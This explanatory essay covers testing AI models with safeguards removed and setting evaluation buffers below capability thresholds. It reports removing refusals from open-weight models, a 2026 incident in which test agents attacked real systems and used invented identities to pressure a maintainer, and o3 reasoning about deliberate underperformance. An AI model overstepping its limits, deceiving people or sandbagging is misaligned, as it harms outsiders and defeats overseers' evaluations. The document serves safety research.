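AI developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that block some of what gets through. The results of testing the finished product therefore depend on both the model's ability and the strength of its safeguards. To measure ability alone, developers also test versions without refusal training or filters. These tests show how much dangerous help people could get from the model if every safeguard failed.

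*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how testing only the release version of a model can mislead evaluators about its capabilities. On one test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the version OpenAI meant to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to comply and gave it further biology training, it scored above 20 per cent, their approximate figure for human experts.

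Refusals are easiest to remove from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights. Anyone who downloads it can retrain it to comply, and people have published "uncensored" versions of several such models. A model that stays on its developer's computers is harder to alter, but users find wordings that get past its refusals, and a thief could copy the weights.

Testing models' hacking ability without safeguards is now routine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls it standard to run these tests without the cyber safeguards used in released models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also switches off developers' filters to find out what a model can do.

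### OpenAI's worst-case study

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model that it could not recall or correct afterwards. Wallace and colleagues at the company played an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker couldn't build such a model from scratch but could give it substantial extra training.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. This training did not necessarily reduce its general ability. They then trained one version further on biology and web searching, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

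The comparison models were o3, which OpenAI kept on its own computers, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| | Biology version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| Against o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the rest; similar on outside tests | Lower on every test where either model succeeded |
| Against open-weight models | Generally the best; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 on outside tests | No comparison |
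| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests | Slight gain, within the margin of error |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, so a model no stronger overall would also be below that threshold. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add at most a little to the biological ability already available in open-weight models. That finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

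A real attacker might have got more out of the model. The researchers' training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other studies had improved results by dividing the work among several agents. They also didn't add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

The researchers also took a shortcut by giving the rival open-weight models no extra training. This made the results more cautious, because it probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

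Comparing each release with existing models can miss a gradual rise in risk, even with better testing. If every new open-weight model is allowed to beat the last by three points, ten releases could add 30 points without any of them looking like a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

### The inability argument

A developer can argue that a model is acceptable because it could not cause a given harm even without safeguards. Google DeepMind's April 2026 safety framework uses this inability argument for models below its capability thresholds.

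Testing a model as if its safeguards had failed is equivalent to keeping the full stopping distance. The developer gives no credit to refusals, filters or monitors, so the safety argument still holds if they all fail together. As long as that argument works, the developer doesn't have to measure how often each safeguard fails, and users don't have to put up with stricter filters.

A railway's stopping distance stays roughly the same from year to year, but AI models become more capable every few months, so a fixed safety margin can become too small.

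Hacking is the clearest case. In OpenAI's 2025 study, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete an attack on any of five cyber ranges (simulated computer networks) without hints. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had ever built. These were different ranges, so the results don't measure the rate of progress. But once a model has passed a test, its developer can't use that test to argue that the model lacks the ability.

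Passing the test doesn't establish how dangerous a model is. Wallace and colleagues treated failure on their ranges as strong evidence that a model lacked skills it would need for a serious attack, but did not treat success as proof that it could carry one out. If a model passes, the developer has to build a harder test or begin relying on safeguards.

A model can quickly go from failing at a harmful task to completing it when the task has many steps. Suppose an attack requires ten steps in a row, and the model has the same chance of completing each.

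| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises from 50 to 80 per cent becomes about 110 times as likely to finish the attack. Many of the failures in OpenAI's study came from general faults, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. Developers were working to correct those faults for ordinary customers, so hacking ability could rise without anyone training for it.

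An attacker with a 0.1 per cent chance of success per attempt would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of their professional-level puzzles. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that on a private copy of some software, but that so many attempts on a live system would risk discovery. Anyone making an inability argument therefore needs to state how many attempts they allow, as well as the attacker's skill and budget.

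Once a developer can no longer argue that the model would be safe without safeguards, it is like a railway using relative braking distance, and it needs evidence that the safeguards work. The test without safeguards still shows how bad a failure could be. Suppose the unprotected model would succeed in 60 of every 100 attempted attacks, and that refusals and a filter each stop 95 per cent of attempts. If the two safeguards fail independently, 0.15 attacks in 100 will succeed, but if someone finds one wording that defeats both, 60 in 100 attacks using it will succeed.

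Those safeguards have to be ready before the model can cause the harm, which is the purpose of the evaluation buffer. An open-weight model may have no second stage, because the developer can't add a filter to copies that other people run. The inability argument therefore has to remain true for as long as anyone keeps a copy, whatever tools become available later.

### Protection built into the weights

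The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a different safeguard for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training. British and American government testers had found that the previous model, Kimi K3, helped with offensive hacking without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

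According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's hacking ability had risen steadily as Moonshot gave it more training for other work. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general data and security tasks in later training. It removed both, kept ordinary programming tasks, and then compared the resulting model with a version trained with both included.

In the in-house test, a model had to write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in real software. Constantin (2026) reports these scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

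| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. An attacker could also make up the difference by trying more times. Moonshot allowed three attempts per task. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, the released model would solve about 94 per cent in five attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it would probably need more than five.

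In the test, each model received the source code and a short hint, and did not have to find a target, get into its network or avoid detection. The scores therefore show only how well a model can do one important part of a real attack.

Moonshot also justified the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. According to Maier, it did not want open weights to push hacking ability past existing limits, and it ranked K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own figures, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's open-weight model to just below it. Moonshot also argued that open access helps defenders, for example when they check old software that rarely gets a security review.

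The comparison with closed models is less reassuring, because their developers can filter requests and withdraw a model that proves too dangerous. Moonshot can do neither for copies of K3.1 Pro on other people's computers. And as closed models improve, a rule that only requires open models to stay behind them will permit increasingly dangerous releases.

An attacker would probably find it harder to undo cuts to training data than to remove refusals, because the model has to be trained on the missing information rather than made to use information it already has. But someone with suitable material and enough computing power could try. A developer applying the brick-wall criterion should therefore assume the cuts have failed and start from 90.5 per cent rather than 81. Such cuts may also achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data used to train gpt-oss, but Wallace and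 colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores when they compared it with a similar model trained without that reduction.

### The July 2026 incident

A model without safeguards can also do harm during the test. In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on a hacking challenge in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

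Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. The tenth was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

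AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had judged this setup acceptable for earlier models and says it was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and a general security alarm drew attention to it on the morning of the 28th. Staff stopped every run within an hour. As with the retailer's agent, detecting the behaviour took far longer than stopping it, because nobody had built a monitor to watch these tests as they ran.

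| Protection | What happened in July | What the plan should have assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' cyber filters | Switched off | No protection |
| The models' own training | Failed to prevent unauthorised actions in 10 runs | No protection |
| Instructions | Did not rule out attacks over the internet or deceiving people | Agents may ignore them |
| Network limits | Open internet access | Essential, because everything above may fail |
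| Monitoring | General alarm, after up to three days | May miss the first harmful action |
| Barrier around AISI's other systems | Held, but no agent tried to break through | Still unproven |
| People outside the test | Refused the malicious code | No protection |

The last row matters because AISI described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases. A busier maintainer might have accepted the code, and a test should not rely for its safety on people who have not agreed to take part.

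Clearer instructions might have helped, but later experiments suggest that AISI could not have relied on them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

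With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28 per cent. The researchers note that operators normally put such limits in the main instructions, not in a summary, and that an instruction placed there might work better. Even so, a protection that fails this often in even one position is a poor substitute for a closed network.

Asking the model what it would do is no safer. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it had answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Five of the other six models in this comparison showed the same inconsistency. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that models frequently attacked without writing any reasoning about possible harm, so a monitor that looks for such reasoning would have little to detect.

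The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Because one failure could make others more likely, a plan should keep each run from affecting the next. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The behaviour also occurred in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain it, but staff should still check that a task is solvable before giving it to an unprotected model.

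A closed network is only useful if it is really closed. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests in which they had been told they had no internet access. According to Anthropic, a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and one outside partner had built all four tests. The assurance that they were offline resembled the false message at Clayton, because it made it easier for the models to mistake real targets for simulated ones. Staff should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before and repeatedly during each series of runs.

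### What isolation costs

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing its test design. The delay lasted about two months, and several teams worked on the changes. Developers who build these protections in advance still have to pay for them but can avoid stopping tests at short notice.

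The effect of isolation on realism is harder to estimate. Suppose a model with internet access could solve 60 of 100 tasks, but 15 of those require tools that a closed network lacks, so it would score 45 in isolation. If the developer treated models scoring below 50 as too weak to be dangerous, isolation would make a dangerous model look acceptable.

The developer can avoid most of that error by copying common tools into the closed network. If an agent requests a tool that is missing, staff can check it, add it and repeat the task. Repeating 15 tasks in 100 would lengthen the test by about 15 per cent, plus the time staff spend on the checks. That seems a small delay to accept to keep an unprotected model off other people's computers.

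Simulated websites and people can replace some of the real ones, but a capable model may recognise that they are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. They also suspected that one newer Anthropic model attacked less partly because it recognised it might be in a test of its conduct.

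This is a serious problem for tests of whether a model would choose to attack, but it matters less for tests of its ability to do so. A model that knows a network is simulated can still show how well it hacks, unless it deliberately underperforms. Developers therefore have less reason to accept the risks of an open network when measuring ability, which is also when they are most likely to have switched the safeguards off.

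Isolation can even make an ability test more accurate. Kimi K3 found the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark online because the test environment let it reach an outside website. Paganini's *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* relays a recommendation to deny network access by default instead of listing forbidden sites, and to examine the model's commands and network traffic as well as its score. In OpenAI's 2025 study, Wallace and colleagues used a list of forbidden sites and saw no cheating, but a list blocks only the sites someone thought to include.

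Some tests may still need internet access. AISI now requires staff to justify that access instead of granting it by default. A developer who allows it should permit only named addresses and check that an agent that ignores every instruction can do no harm through them.

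## Setting the evaluation buffer below a capability threshold

Safeguards can take months to build, so a developer has to start on them while its models are still below the capability threshold. The evaluation buffer sets how far below the threshold this work starts. If the buffer is too small, a model will cross the threshold before the safeguards are working, but a buffer that is too large will make the developer spend money on safeguards before they are needed and may hold back a harmless model.

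### The parts of the buffer

Several things can use up the distance between a test result and the threshold.

- Models improve before the next test. A finished model doesn't get better by itself, but its developer may train it further or replace it, and users find better tools for it.
- The developer needs time to run the next test, decide what the result means and install safeguards.
- Other people may get more out of the model than the testers did, which is the elicitation gap.
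- The test may give a wrong reading.

A simple formula covers all of these except the wrong reading:

buffer = e × 2^(T/D)

- e is the elicitation factor, the number of times greater the ability others could bring out is than the ability the test brought out.
- T is the time to cover, from one test until the safeguards prompted by the next test are working.
- D is the doubling time, in which the models' measured ability doubles.

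T must start at the earlier test because, in the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger there and keeps improving. Suppose tests are three months apart, running a test and deciding on it takes one month, and installing safeguards takes two. T is then six months. If others could get 1.5 times as much out of the model and ability doubles every six months, the buffer is 1.5 × 2, or 3. If ability doubles every three months, it is 1.5 × 4, or 6.

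The developer should act when the evaluation result reaches the threshold divided by the buffer. If the threshold is the ability to do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, that point is about 13 hours in the slower case and under 7 hours in the faster one.

### How large the elicitation gap can be

An elicitation factor (e) of 1.5 suits a developer who tests thoroughly. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompts and tools. Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. A developer who measured ability by equivalent training computation and left out one of these techniques would typically need an e of at least 5. With a three-month doubling time, an e of 5 would raise the buffer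 from 6 to 20.

If the testers use the technique themselves, the result already includes its effect. The gap then consists of techniques they left out and those nobody has invented yet. Testing without safeguards removes the part of the gap caused by refusals, but not the part caused by poor prompts or missing tools.

Giving a model extra attempts has limited benefit. METR, which measures AI models' abilities, runs each task six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. More retries could therefore raise GPT-5's success rate on these tasks to about two-thirds, but probably not much further without better tools or methods.

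### A scale that can be multiplied

The formula needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as task length or effective compute. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

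A percentage score is unsuitable for division because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Dividing a threshold of 60 per cent by 6 gives a trigger of 10 per cent, but a model that scores 60 per cent cannot double its score. Scores can also jump, as in the earlier example of a ten-step attack. If an index already rises steadily as models improve, the developer should subtract a number of points from the threshold instead of dividing it.

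Even task length doesn't measure difficulty consistently. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sixfold buffer below a 30-minute threshold would put the trigger at 5 minutes, and a small improvement could carry a model across the entire buffer. Horizons for software work passed that range some time ago, but METR expects horizons to differ greatly between fields, so the problem may still matter in others.

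### METR's task-length trend

METR first estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, which shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The table shows the formula's result for each estimate, with e at 1.5 and T at six months.

| Trend | Doubling time | Buffer | Trigger for a 40-hour threshold |
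|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | About 7 months | 2.7 | 14.7 hours |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 4.8 | 8.3 hours |
| Since 2024, enlarged set | 89 days | 6.2 | 6.4 hours |

Changing the tasks alone increased the buffer by about 30 per cent. The starting date mattered more, and a developer would need a good reason to prefer the slower rate measured from 2019.

The doubling time is nevertheless better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error of that size would change a buffer of 6 to somewhere between 5.3 and 7. But if the human times were wrong by as much as they vary from person to person, every horizon could be too high or too low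 by a factor of 2.3.

To cover that error as well, the developer would have to multiply the buffer by 2.3, from 6 to about 14. This combines worst cases as the safe braking model does. But some of the error may cancel out. If the developer chose the threshold by measuring a model already known to be dangerous, using the same tasks and human times, both figures would be wrong by the same factor and the ratio between them would be right.

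Long tasks are the hardest to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its enlarged set that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others take. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A 40-hour threshold is above that limit, but a trigger below 7 hours is under it, so a generous buffer also puts the warning where the test works best. Once models have passed 16 hours, the developer needs new tasks to see how close they are to the threshold. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

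The trend may also make models look too capable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If real work is the right standard, a developer relying on the extrapolation would act about five doublings too early, which is 15 months at a three-month doubling time. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. But some attacks resemble a benchmark more than office work, because the attacker has a clear goal and can tell at once whether an attempt has succeeded. The developer should therefore decide separately for each harm how much to discount the extrapolated horizon.

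Measured growth also depends on what a test permits. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Those models improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A developer using a similarly restricted test could underestimate the growth available to attackers, who face no such limits.

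Growth may have sped up again since the trends in the table were measured. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that abilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. With a six-month doubling time, that range would raise a buffer of 3 to between 3.7 and 12. Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

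### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different measure of progress, the company's record of pretraining loss (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models. Loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

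Loss and task length are different scales, and nobody has shown that they move in proportion, so dividing a six-month doubling time by seven would misuse the figure of seven. It would give a 192-fold buffer and put the trigger for a 40-hour threshold at about 12 minutes, far below what current models can do.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now estimates the acceleration in loss at 4 to 10 times, depending on how it fits the trend, but finds no matching break in two broad indices of ability. Three METR researchers suggested that this may be because models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer. Progress in that skill can raise test results without changing the loss.

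gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered a simpler account. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and the delayed improvements then arrived together. The steep section would in that case be a burst that ends once OpenAI has caught up. There may also be a fault in the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted but did not rule out the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and noted OpenAI's admission that its sample of text was small.

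Even a temporary burst of growth could carry a model across a threshold between two tests. Testing more often until the cause is clear makes more sense than permanently enlarging the buffer, which would be wasteful if growth slowed again.

### What developers and the EU require

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and for tests that could give warning at a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. Because effective compute could grow fourfold between tests, the sixfold buffer left a factor of 1.5 to cover the elicitation gap and everything else.

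Anthropic found the rule hard to follow in the policy's first year, which it reviewed in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). In one field, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company wrote that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". Some tests also lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step. One round of testing finished three days late.

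Anthropic then dropped the number and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. That was a reasonable concern, but under the formula a longer interval requires a larger buffer. With a three-month doubling time, three extra months double the buffer a developer needs, so the longer interval is an improvement only if the extra care at least halves the elicitation factor. With a six-month doubling time, the extra care has to cut the factor by about 30 per cent.

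Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from 8 July 2026, still has no numerical buffer. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of deciding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a reader may be relying on seven-month-old information just before the next report appears. If ability doubled every three months, it would have grown fivefold by then.

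A buffer can be hard to define, as one of the policy's thresholds shows. Anthropic would treat AI research as dangerously automated if, among other conditions, overall progress ran at double its earlier rate. METR's estimate for Anthropic was also about double, though perhaps against a different baseline, with a plausible range from well below that level to well above it. A developer could act at 1.5 times the earlier rate, but with an estimate this uncertain, it might not know whether it had passed 1.5 or 2.5. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, "may be sensible", but does not set any for this risk.

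Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level, to give warning when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold to restore the buffer between the two levels. Google does not publish the size of this buffer.

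An adjustable buffer suits a changing doubling time, but a developer under commercial pressure could keep postponing action. If Google decides after an alert that the model is still far from the critical level, it may respond by resetting the alert. Developers should therefore write down in advance what evidence would justify a reset. Google also leaves open the option of choosing some safeguards only when a model reaches the critical level. The time to choose and build them would then be added to T when the buffer has already run out.

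OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also has no numerical buffer. It uses automated tests with "indicator thresholds" set in advance. A model that reaches one may already have a dangerous level of ability, and slower expert investigations can then check the result. Any allowance for future growth therefore depends on where OpenAI sets the thresholds.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, is more explicit. Signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must account for improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The Code does not require signatories to assume that every safeguard has failed, and it gives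 no figure for the margin. Google's framework includes the same three considerations, but only among factors that its assessment "could take into account".

### When the warning test never sounds

An evaluation buffer fails totally when the warning test gives no warning as the model passes first the trigger and then the threshold. If the test never gives a warning, no finite margin is enough, just as no following distance is enough for a train without brakes. The developer can allow for a limited number of missed warnings by adding an interval to T for each. In the example with a three-month doubling time, allowing for one missed warning raises the buffer from 6 to 12, and allowing for two raises it to 24.

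This works only if the next test is likely to succeed where the last one failed. That can be true when the last test was done poorly, since the team may notice the missing tool or technique and add it. But if the same people repeat the same method, as they might when a deadline is close, the next test will fail in the same way.

A model that recognises tests may defeat all of them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A later study, listed in METR's *Notes*, used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of models' conduct and 36 of their ability. It reported in November 2026 that recent models were increasingly able to tell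 tests from ordinary use, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait.

This matters for ability tests because a model that can distinguish them from other tests could hold back only where doing so would be useful. Good conduct on the other tests would then be weak evidence that it had tried its hardest on the ability tests.

Researchers have seen models underperform on purpose in experiments. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research described a test in which OpenAI's o3 model read that it would not be released if it did too well at chemistry. In its written reasoning, the model considered deliberately getting some answers wrong to stay below the limit. Because the researchers had given the model this motive, the case shows that a model can work out the strategy, but not how often one would do so in a normal test.

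Sandbagging is difficult to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by AISI researchers, one team trained some models to underperform in certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed because some models imitated a weaker model convincingly. A little training on the task, even with a single correct example, restored the underperforming models' full performance. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove deception.

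That false alarm hardly matters for setting a buffer, because the developer needs to know what the model can do. If brief training raises the score, the higher score is the better measure of capability, whatever caused the increase. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers had trained the models to underperform, and a model that came to underperform without being deliberately trained to might be harder to correct.

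### Three ways to cover a missed warning

The developer can test more often. The table assumes a doubling time of three months, an elicitation factor of 1.5, and three months to run a test and install safeguards.

| Months between tests | Buffer | Buffer that also covers one missed test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 48 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

A single missed warning adds only about a quarter to the buffer when tests are monthly, but quadruples it when they are six months apart. However, METR usually needs at least one to two weeks for one of its time-horizon evaluations, so a similar monthly test would take up a quarter to half of a team's time. Rushed testing could also widen the elicitation gap. Going from quarterly to monthly tests cuts the ordinary buffer by a factor of 1.6, but raising e by the same factor would cancel the benefit. Running a low-effort automated test each month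 and a thorough one every six months may avoid most of the problem.

Building the safeguards in advance can reduce the required buffer as much as monthly testing does. If the developer needs only one month to test and switch them on, quarterly tests require a buffer of 3.8, the same as monthly tests with a three-month response. Building in advance also helps when the doubling time is uncertain, because errors in D matter less when T is shorter.

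Frequent testing doesn't help against a model that always recognises the test, so the developer also needs a signal that fails for different reasons. Pretraining loss is a candidate because developers can measure it before the later training in which a model learns to act as an assistant, and it doesn't depend on the finished model trying its best. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and thought the measure useful for research, but saw drawbacks in using it to set limits. According to Techkoll, Kaplan found that large-scale reinforcement learning had produced big gains in ability with almost no change in loss.

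Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that reasoning models with the same pretraining loss improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models behave similarly, a developer watching only the loss could miss about half the growth in ability. Loss therefore works better as an additional warning sign than as a replacement for ability tests.

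Another signal is how much the model speeds up its developer's own work. Google uses this for its thresholds on AI research, reasoning that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into such work than Google does. That argument doesn't apply to biological weapons or hacking, where an attacker may try things that no employee would. A developer should respond as soon as any of its chosen signals reaches its trigger, as with a panel of monitors.

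The remaining option is to act as if the model had crossed the threshold, which applies the brick-wall criterion to the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, adding stronger protections against misuse for biological and chemical weapons before it had established that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but found a crossing increasingly hard to rule out with confidence. It still published the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed.

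The cost of starting safeguards early depends on how far the assumed doubling time is from the true one. Suppose safeguards cost £2 million a month in computing power and wrongly blocked requests. A developer who assumes a three-month doubling time chooses a buffer of 6. If the true figure is six months, a buffer of 3 would have been enough, and the safeguards start six months too early, at a cost of £12 million. If the developer instead chooses a buffer of 3 and ability doubles every three months, the safeguards start three months late.

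If both doubling times are equally likely, the larger buffer is worth buying when the expected harm from three unprotected months exceeds £12 million. If the faster growth has only a one-in-five chance, that figure rises to £48 million. Both sums are small compared with the harm possible from a model that could help someone cause mass deaths.

The developer could instead keep the smaller buffer and delay a release when the safeguards aren't ready. If a new model would earn £50 million a month, a three-month delay would cost £150 million, far more than running the safeguards six months early. A delay also doesn't reduce the risk from a model that has been stolen or that employees are already using.

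Some protections are much more burdensome than filters and reports. For a model that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams, Google recommends exceptional security, acknowledges that this may substantially slow innovation, and argues that the whole industry would have to adopt it. A developer unsure whether its test has failed can introduce logging, filters and risk reports as though the model had crossed the threshold, and begin the slowest preparatory work for expensive security. It can delay the most disruptive restrictions until it has a second signal, provided it could still put them in place before the buffer runs out.
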